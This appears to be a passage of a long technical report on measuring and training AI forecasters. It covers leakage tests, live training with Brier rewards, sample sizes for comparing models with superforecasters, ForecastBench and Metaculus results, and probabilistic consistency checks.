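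Finally, a forecaster's training data may include events after its published cutoff. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, denied having information about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. The answer could have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a visit. The release date is a safer limit, because a model's weights can't contain news from after its release. Ye and colleagues applied this rule with a model released on 28 July 2025 and forecast dates starting on 1 August.

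### Testing for leakage

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that the usual test for leakage, where a model remembers the answers to past questions, doesn't work. The test compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and the tester concludes that there is leakage if the model does much better on the older ones. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so they couldn't have memorised any answers. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions. A model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, and its knowledge then goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

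Their first solution is to look for a sudden jump in error at the model's training cutoff. Useful background knowledge should fade gradually with time, but memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a jump there is a sign of leakage. The second is to compare the model with an older one whose cutoff precedes all the questions. Suppose the newer model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model's scores are 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions. The newer model's score worsened by 0.05 and the older model's by 0.02, so the estimated leakage is 0.03. This assumes that both models' background knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimate will be too high.

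Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a model's score on a past event. Suppose that, without that memory, the model would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the score by a fraction w(2 − w). The distortion is largest on surprising outcomes that the press covered heavily.

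Zhang and Stadie found a jump at the cutoff in one of the leading models they tested. They found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five others that the usual test would have flagged, though they may have missed small leaks.

A more direct test is to give the model only a date and ask what happened. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies models that read central-bank statements, uses this test. It warns against comparing the answers with chance, because a model that has never seen the outcomes doesn't guess at random. For example, a model that has learned that inflation usually changes slowly will often predict the next quarter's inflation correctly without having memorized it.

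### Training live

A supervisor can avoid most of these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* does this every day. At 20:00 it selects 500 yes-or-no questions due to resolve the next day, from about 2,000 candidates on 72 websites. The model searches and forecasts, and the system stores every step. At 20:30 the next evening, a program looks up the answers, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model.

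The developers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested each day's version of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days.

On average, 36% of the questions had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Some websites published late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. If postponed events drop out of the training set, the model may learn to underestimate delays. The model can also read prediction markets, so part of the improvement could come from learning to find and copy their odds.

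*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a similar loop, but its reward depends only on whether the outcome the model considered most likely was correct, which doesn't encourage calibration.

The same system could handle one-year questions. After the first year, outcomes would arrive every day, as they do now. But each outcome would grade a forecast the model made a year and hundreds of updates earlier, so much of what the reward reinforced or discouraged might no longer apply to the current version.

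### Several forecasts from one outcome

One outcome can also be used to grade forecasts from different dates. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues took 1,028 Polymarket events and had the model forecast each one on several dates before it resolved, giving 3,965 forecasting tasks. For each forecast, the model could search only the news available by that date. They scored each forecast separately against the eventual outcome.

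A model trained on multiple dates per event scored 0.626 on a 0-to-2 scale where lower is better, while a model trained on one date per event scored 0.668. The multi-date model's advantage grew with the forecast horizon.

| Time to resolution | Advantage of multi-date training |
|---|---|
| Within 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |

The extra tasks give the model practice at forecasting from different amounts of evidence, but they don't provide extra outcomes. If an unlikely event happens, the reward pushes up the forecasts for all of that event's dates, so the 3,965 tasks contain much less independent information than 3,965 separate events would.

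Ye and colleagues also tried letting the model keep a notebook from one date to the next. This version scored 0.630, no better than starting afresh each time. They suggest this happened because the reward gave no credit for notes that improved later forecasts.

### Using a later forecast as the label

A supervisor who can't wait for the outcome may be able to use a later forecast, made after more news has arrived, as the training label. Suppose an event has a 50% chance today, and next week's news will move that to 90% or 10% with equal probability. The outcome label will be 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Next week's forecast will be 0.9 or 0.1, which also averages 0.5 but has a variance of only 0.4² = 0.16.

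The difference, 0.09, is the uncertainty that remains after the news (0.9 × 0.1). Outcome labels include this remaining randomness and later forecasts don't, so the supervisor learns as much from 64 later forecasts as from 100 outcomes. The advantage can be larger. In the earlier SpaceX example, the right forecast is 0.8 after a good test flight and 0.3 after a bad one. Labels from after the test have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for outcomes, so each is as informative as four outcomes.

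These figures assume that the later forecasts are right. If they are 0.03 too high on average, the expected squared error after N comparable events is 0.16/N + 0.0009, compared with 0.25/N for outcomes. The two errors are equal at N = 100, and outcomes give the smaller error when N is larger. With a bias of 0.05, the errors are equal at N = 36.

Lee and colleagues propose using either a later market price or the model's own later forecast as a training label before the outcome is known. They consider a market price most useful when it has moved a long way and is now close to 0 or 1, if the market is well calibrated. The model's own later forecast is useful only because it draws on newer information, so today's forecast can't serve as its own label. They have tested only the market version, in a simulation.

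The method relies on the rule that honest forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If a forecaster expects its probability to average 60% next week, it already has reason to say 60% today. Today's forecast should therefore equal the average of the forecasts that might follow it.

An individual forecast can still be more likely to move one way than the other. Suppose a model gives a 0.20 probability that two leaders will meet within 19 days, and the chance of a meeting is the same each day until they meet. There is a 92% chance that they don't meet in the first week, in which case the forecast should fall to about 0.13. In the other 8% of cases they meet and the probability rises to 1, which brings the average back to 0.20. A supervisor who uses later forecasts as labels only for questions that are still open will miss the cases where the leaders met, and will teach the model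 to forecast 0.13 from the start. The labels must therefore include questions that resolved in the meantime.

Satisfying the rule against drift doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. A model that outputs 50% every day until the deadline satisfies it without using any news.

### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, developed this idea into a general method. In his example, a weatherman predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional approach compares each prediction with Saturday's weather once it is known. A temporal-difference method instead moves Monday's prediction towards Tuesday's, Tuesday's towards Wednesday's, and so on, and compares only the last prediction with the actual weather.

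For a forecast p on day t, the update is

new p(t) = p(t) + α × [p(t + 1) − p(t)]

where α is a small number that controls the speed of learning. The daily differences add up to the gap between the first forecast and the outcome, so over many weeks both approaches use the same information. They assign blame differently. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 90% from Tuesday to Friday, and Saturday is dry. The conventional approach lowers Monday's forecast. The temporal-difference method raises it, because the evidence on Tuesday pointed to rain, and lowers only Friday's. If a 90% forecast on Friday really is too high, repeated dry Saturdays will bring it down, and the correction will then work its way back to Monday over the following weeks.

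Sutton proved that, in special cases, such methods converge on the best predictions, and argued that they are more accurate than conventional methods on most real prediction problems. The proofs don't cover large language models, where changing one forecast also changes many others.

### How errors travel backwards

A forecaster trained on later forecasts inherits their mistakes. Suppose a bill has an even chance of getting through committee. The model gives bills that get through a 90% chance of becoming law, when the true figure is 60%, and correctly gives bills that fail there a 10% chance. Its forecast before the committee vote will settle at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, but the true probability is 0.35. The earlier forecast is off by 15 points, half of the later 30-point error, because half of the bills reach the stage where the model is wrong.

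Errors can also build up over a long chain. If a supervisor trains ten-year forecasts on nine-year forecasts, nine-year forecasts on eight-year ones, and so on, and each step adds one percentage point of bias, the ten-year forecasts will be ten points off. Outcomes directly correct only the one-year forecasts at the end of the chain. A supervisor should therefore use a later forecast as a label only until the outcome is known, then replace it with the outcome. A market price is a safer label than the model's own forecast, because the market is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

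Comparing successive forecasts can also help without changing the model's weights. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Milkyway that returns to an open question several times, compares its notes and writes itself advice. In one case it had to predict a migration figure for the Chinese province of Hebei. It first answered 35.2 because it used the wrong statistic. It then added advice to its notes to stay cautious until it found the right one, and later added where to look. Its final answer was 5.24, while a version without the notes answered 27.18. The true figure was 4.48.

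Between four days and one day before resolution, Milkyway's scores rose by 9 to 13 points more (out of 100) than those of the same model without notes. This result is preliminary because it comes from only two sets of questions, one of 35 and one of 28. The advice in the notes also applied only to the question that produced it.

### From weeks to years

All the training described here covers short horizons: one day in *FutureWorld*, up to several weeks in *Future-as-Label* and at most 90 days in *Do Your Own Research*. The forecast dates in *AlphaBet* span seven months. The *AlphaBet* model's larger gains at horizons beyond 14 days are encouraging, but it had also trained on forecasts made soon after each question opened. The results show that training at longer horizons helps at those horizons. They don't show whether training at horizons of weeks helps with forecasts for years ahead.

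Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on questions running to 2028, but they could check only whether its answers were consistent with one another, since most of the outcomes were unknown.

Some skills probably carry over from short-term questions to long-term ones, such as reading the resolution criteria carefully and starting from how often similar events have happened. But a model can have an excellent record on short-term questions and still make errors that matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a model estimates 2%. On a one-month question, the error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, which no realistic test could detect. Over ten years, the true probability that the event happens at least once is 70%, the model's forecast is 91%, and the error adds about 0.04.

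The order of the training data may also matter. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on events in date order has already learned what happened the week before each one, so it only gets practice at forecasting a short way ahead. If the events are shuffled, the model may learn about an election before being asked who will win the primary. Chandak and colleagues tried both orders and found no notable difference, but their questions had short horizons.

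A supervisor could directly test how much skill learned on short-horizon questions carries over to horizons of a year or more. The supervisor would take a model released in April 2025 and train one copy only on questions with horizons of less than a month, and another on longer ones as well. Both copies would then get an archive that ends in May 2025 and forecast questions with deadlines in late 2026. The longer training questions would need to come from before the test period, and the model must not already know their answers.

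Even then, all the test questions would cover the same eighteen months. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may fail in a downturn, and a test within the same boom wouldn't reveal the problem. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different forecast dates. Few such periods exist for long horizons, and a five-year test today would need a model from 2021, which would be far weaker than current ones.

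Until there are such tests, a supervisor can claim that a model is accurate only for the horizons, subjects and periods in which its forecasts have been scored against outcomes. A five-year forecast may still be the best one available, but the supervisor should label it as untested and not attach a calibration figure from forecasts that resolved within weeks. Intermediate questions can provide some evidence sooner. A model that predicts how far respiratory infections will fall by 2040 can also forecast the rate for 2027 and each later year. Large errors in the early years would give reason to doubt the 2040 forecast, although good early results would not confirm it.

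## Testing whether the model beats people with few resolved questions

A supervisor can test whether a model forecasts better than people by having both answer the same questions on the same dates and comparing their scores. Detecting small differences in skill takes hundreds of resolved questions, but some of the best-known contests between AI systems and top human forecasters have had fewer than a hundred.

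### Running a paired comparison

A fair test has four steps:

1. Choose the questions and the forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.
2. Collect both sides' forecasts at the same time, without letting either side see the other's.
3. For each question, subtract the model's Brier score from the people's.
4. Average these differences and estimate the uncertainty by event, so that ten questions about one election don't count as ten independent results.

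Metaculus follows the first two steps in its tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. It hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots, and it uses other questions to pick the ten bots that will be compared with the professionals. If it picked them using the questions both groups answer, it would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions.

The model and the people should also get the same statistical corrections. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus and others, describes a system that appeared to beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But the system had scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by correcting the superforecasters' answers too. Its model still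 scored better, even when the superforecasters got the correction that improved their score most.

Scoring the model and the people on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because a surprising outcome worsens both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Suppose each side's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, while the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. Testing the two sides on separate sets of questions would then take eight times as many questions per side for the same precision.

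### How many questions a test needs

Researchers commonly design a test to detect a real gap 80% of the time, while reporting a gap that doesn't exist only 5% of the time. If the gap is g and the paired differences have standard deviation s, the number of independent questions needed is about

n = 7.85 × (s/g)²

For a Brier gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about 780 questions.

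The number depends mainly on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose an event has true probability p, the model forecasts exactly p, and people are off by Δ. The model's expected lead is then Δ², and the standard deviation of the difference is 2Δ√(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the formula gives

n = 31.4 × p(1 − p)/Δ²

| Correct forecast | Wrong forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 200 |
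| 50% | 60% | 780 |
| 50% | 55% | 3,100 |
| 10% | 20% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 3,100 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who wants a model to estimate small risks. In 3,100 questions, about 31 events will happen if the right probability is 1%, and about 62 if it is 2%. With far fewer questions, chance can easily hide that difference. Using the log score doesn't help, because the test would need about 4,000 questions.

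The number of resolved questions needed falls with the square of the disagreement between the model and the people, so a supervisor can save effort by collecting forecasts on many questions and resolving only those where the two are far apart. The supervisor must choose these questions using only the forecasts, and the result then applies only to questions with such large disagreements.

A test that finds no significant gap doesn't show that the two sides are equal, because it may have had too few questions. Under the same assumptions, showing that two equally good forecasters are within 0.01 of each other takes about 860 questions, slightly more than detecting a gap of that size.

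### When questions share a cause

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, compared its forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket's prices, using both as they stood the day before the 2026 midterm elections (*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, 2026). The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call.

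In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters put the Democrat's chance of winning 9 to 11 points higher than the market did, and all three Democrats won. These races account for about 0.011 of the 0.015 gap. The three wins may reflect a single fact, that Democrats did better than traders expected, and would then count as little more than one result. Even with 16 independent races, a test could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.07 or more.

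If each event has m questions and their score differences have a correlation of r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 1,700 questions instead of about 780. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to draw events at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and include all the questions about each event drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the average difference varies.

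### Testing for information the price lacks

A model that can see a prediction market may score well by repeating the market price. The supervisor should therefore record the price the model saw and score that price as a forecast on the same questions. If the model's average score is no better than the price's, copying the price would have done at least as well.

A model that loses to the price may still know something that traders don't. To check, the supervisor fits a blend of the two to past outcomes:

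blend = price + w × (forecast − price)

The weight w is the one that gives the blend the best Brier score. Suppose that when the model is 10 points above the price, events happen 3 points more often than the price implies. The best weight is then 0.3. If the model's disagreements with the price carry no information, the best weight is zero. If the best weight is above one half, the model is more accurate than the price.

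Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater ran this test on two sets of past questions. They scored the blend on each question using weights fitted to all the others.

| Question set | Model | Price | Blend | Weight on model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| 1,610 questions from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |

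On the first set, the model had seen the market price, and blending in more of the price made its forecasts slightly worse. Without the price, it scored 0.085, still better than the market. On the second set, the model scored worse than the market, but blending its forecasts with the market price gave a better score than the price alone. The scores imply that the model's forecasts and the market price typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and that the best forecast was on average about a third of the way from the price to the model's forecast.

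The second set is effectively smaller than its forecast count suggests, because it has five forecasts for each of only 322 markets. Both sets were also backtests, in which leakage can look like information missing from the market price, although removing all the suspicious search results barely changed the model's score. Alur and colleagues then tested the model on 64 live markets, where leakage is impossible. The model scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 660 questions if the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.1.

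*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a similar benefit from blending in a narrow kind of market, where people bet on which words company executives will use in earnings calls.

### ForecastBench in July 2026

ForecastBench asks AI systems 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, generated by applying templates to data such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

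The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis is true, was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

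AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

The human scores come from one round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions. AI systems have mostly answered later questions. To compare scores across different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, recalculated these adjusted scores in August. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022.

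The superforecasters' figure is based on 57 resolved market questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035. With that much noise, we can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.024 or more, roughly five times the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. More AI forecasts can't fix this, because most of the uncertainty is in the superforecasters' figure.

Scores published on different dates are not comparable either. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The index includes the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, and newly resolved questions had raised that average.

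The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from it had appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment raised several objections in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and repeated them after the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its factual points are correct.

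Its main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Human forecasters have also gained new tools since 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%.

The superforecasters also worked under poor conditions. They answered many questions in little time, worked alone and didn't update their forecasts. An average of about eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 and lets them discuss it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of several superforecasters is unfair to the model. That objection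 applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about new situations. One of the institute's example questions is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

Another objection is that models anchor to market prices. When GPT-4.5 was given the prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Yang and colleagues also found that most models stay close to the prices they are given. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The test covered little more than a dozen decisions, because it went back only to November 2024 and the Federal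 Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year.

The anchoring objection has two good replies. First, the superforecasters saw market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Second, copying market prices can't explain a score better than the prices themselves would get. Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the August index, while a forecaster who copied the price shown in the question would score 70.9, and one who copied the price on the day forecasts were due would score 72.3.

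### Whether any entrant beat the price

Dominus also tested whether each of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions beat the market. For each entrant, Dominus repeatedly drew random samples of its questions to measure how much its average adjusted score varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entrants were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Without the correction, Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.017.

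Dominus concludes that no entrant demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the test compared entrants with a later price. ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due, while the adjusted score uses the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant that copied the older price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the newer price, and with enough questions it would test as reliably worse.

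The figure of 442 therefore probably overstates how many entrants did worse than copying. Dominus made a simpler comparison with the price entrants saw and found that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying it, though this count ignores chance. For the same reason, Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably beat the price they saw by more than reported. If the two prices differ by the usual amount on their questions, the lead is about 0.030 for Cassi's system and 0.025 for the superforecasters.

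The correction for multiple tests is also strict, since with 527 entrants the best one would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass on its own. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human comparison since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it already led the leaderboard on many of the same questions. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had predicted that, with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

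The evidence that ordinary models depend on the price is much stronger. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their typical index score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a developer of forecasting systems, reaches a similar result with a different test. It fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the model's forecast, then compares their average log scores. Even a useless forecast appears to improve the score by 1/(2N) on average, where N is the number of questions, because the second formula fits some of the noise. The paper subtracts this false gain, which is 0.01 with 50 questions.

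Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, the corrected gain from a model's forecast averaged 0.0012, and newer models did no better than older ones. The corrected gain averaged 0.091 for 23 superforecasters in the 2024 round. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' gain exceeded the models' by 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Part of the human advantage may come from correcting known biases in market prices rather than from new information, and the data are too limited to separate the two.

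The result is consistent with the findings of Alur and colleagues because their system searches the news extensively, while most of the models in the 25 rounds were baselines with little or no access to current news. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, had a higher average gain (0.0040), but this advantage nearly disappears when their best round is excluded.

A supervisor can't rank models for originality by subtracting the market's score from each model's score. When every model answers the same questions, the subtraction leaves their order unchanged. In the 2024 round, the top-ranked of 130 model set-ups was a version of GPT-4o that had been given the market price. It still scored worse than the market, and its forecasts added no information beyond the market's.

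### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In each tournament, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus combines each team's answers and reports a head-to-head score, which for yes-or-no questions is 100 times the difference in log score. A negative score means the professionals did better.

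| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the last row. The summer result is therefore consistent with a modest lead for either side, but it rules out a human lead as large as the one in spring 2025. Confirming a gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions if scores vary as much as they did in the spring 2026 tournament.

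Most of the improvement happened between the 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments. The further change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be due to chance.

The spring tournament also shows why counting wins is misleading. The professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, and the average scores were nearly equal.

In the summer tournament, four of the ten individual professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining bots into a team improves their score, but adding weak bots undoes this benefit. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

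Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The cup is a weaker test than the paired tournaments because some participants answer far fewer questions than others.

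### Forecasts about AI progress

Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As an example, Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

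Forecasts about ForecastBench may also have been too cautious. Good Judgment describes a survey published in February 2026 that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Five months later, several systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters, although none had clearly beaten them.

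A single 5% forecast that turns out wrong proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, but they probably share a cause. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI research will be wrong about many benchmarks and proofs at once, so twenty such misses may contain little more information than a few independent ones. Alexander notes that some experts don't accept that there is a problem.

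Agreement between people and models is not reassuring here, since both have made the same mistake. A test that compares them with each other would also miss it, because they get identical scores if both give 5% to events that happen 30% of the time. The supervisor needs to check forecasts about AI against outcomes separately from forecasts about elections and share prices, which would otherwise dominate the average score.

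A supervisor could raise forecasts of AI progress to allow for past errors, but there are too few independent results to estimate the size of the correction. Raising them could also make the forecasts worse if progress slows.

### What the record supports for each type of question

The case for using AI forecasters is strong on questions drawn from regular data series. By August 2026, 521 of the superforecasters' dataset questions had resolved, far more than their 57 market questions. On ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. However, some questions come from the same data series, so the effective sample size is smaller than 521. Developers also know the data sources and can train for them, so a supervisor should test the model again on series it hasn't been trained on.

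On questions with an active prediction market, a model should still be compared with the market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that no pair of models beat the market overall, and that models came closest when the price was near 50%. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench. A supervisor could therefore give a model more weight when the market is uncertain and very little when the price is close to 0% or 100%, after checking both weights on past outcomes. A good average score on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence of skill on uncertain ones, because about half of those questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

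Metaculus offers the best evidence on short-term questions where the model has no human forecast to copy. A team of the best bots performs about as well as a team of professionals, but the uncertainty is several points either way. The results for separate question formats are based on too few questions to be useful. In the spring, bots scored 3.47 points better than the professionals on 21 numerical questions and 5.02 points worse on nine multiple-choice questions.

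For rare events, a supervisor can't yet tell whether people or models are better. Distinguishing a correct 1% forecast from a 2% one would take more than 50 times as many questions as the superforecasters' 57 market questions. Pooling rare events from many subjects would give a larger sample, but a good average across floods, coups and bank failures could hide serious errors in any one of them.

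## Checking forecasts against each other before outcomes are known

A supervisor who can't tell whether a single forecast is right can still find mistakes by asking the model related questions. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one forecast is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. The supervisor can spot this without knowing the outcome or being good at forecasting, so the check works even for questions that won't resolve for years.

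A trader could profit from the mistake. Suppose the model will buy or sell contracts that pay $1, at prices equal to its probabilities. The trader sells it a contract on the event for $0.60 and a contract against the event for $0.50. The trader takes in $1.10 and has to pay $1.00 on exactly one of the contracts, which leaves a profit of $0.10 whatever happens. If the forecasts added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy both contracts instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. As Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities break a basic rule of probability.

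The gap also sets a minimum error. The forecasts of 60% and 50% are 10 points too high in total, so the squared error is smallest if each is 5 points too high. In general, if the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to g more or less than 100%, their average squared distance from the true probabilities is at least g²/4, which is 0.0025 here. The actual errors may be far larger, and the check doesn't show which forecast is worse.

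### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process in four steps:

1. They collected base questions: 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, 1,000 generated from news articles, and 900 invented ones about events up to 2028.
2. GPT-4o wrote related questions, such as the negation of one question or a combination of two. A model rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest together. Another check rejected questions without the intended logical relationship.
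3. The forecaster answered each question separately.
4. A program measured how badly the answers broke the rule.

They used ten rules, six of which are in the table, where P(A) is the forecast for event A. Of the other four, three concern "either A or B" questions and one extends the conditional rule to three events.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same however the question is worded |
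| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

One set of questions for the expected-evidence rule asks whether the space industry's annual revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and whether the Democrats will win the House in the 2026 midterms. Suppose that, before the midterms, a model gave the Democrats an 80% chance. It put the chance of $1 trillion at 10% if they won and 20% if they lost. Its overall forecast for the revenue then has to be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 12%. A forecast of 25% would be inconsistent whatever the Democrats' chances were, because it is higher than both conditional forecasts. (The rule against predictable drift applies the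 same idea to forecasts made at different times.)

The generated questions must match the rule exactly. "Will the Republicans win?" is not quite the negation of "Will the Democrats win?", because a third party could win, so forecasts of 48% and 50% would be consistent.

### Measuring a violation

If prices were fixed, the trader could make an unlimited profit from even a tiny gap by repeating the same bets. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker that changes its price as the trader buys and sells. Moving the price of an event from a to p earns the trader log(p/a) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

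Suppose the model forecasts a for an event and b for its negation. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same either way. This gives

guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the sum of the square roots is √0.30 + √0.20 = 0.9949, and the profit is 0.0102. The trader earns this by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.086 on the first contract and gains 0.096 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.117 on the first and loses 0.106 on the second.

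Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair narrowly fails. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.10, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057. It is larger because the logarithm penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

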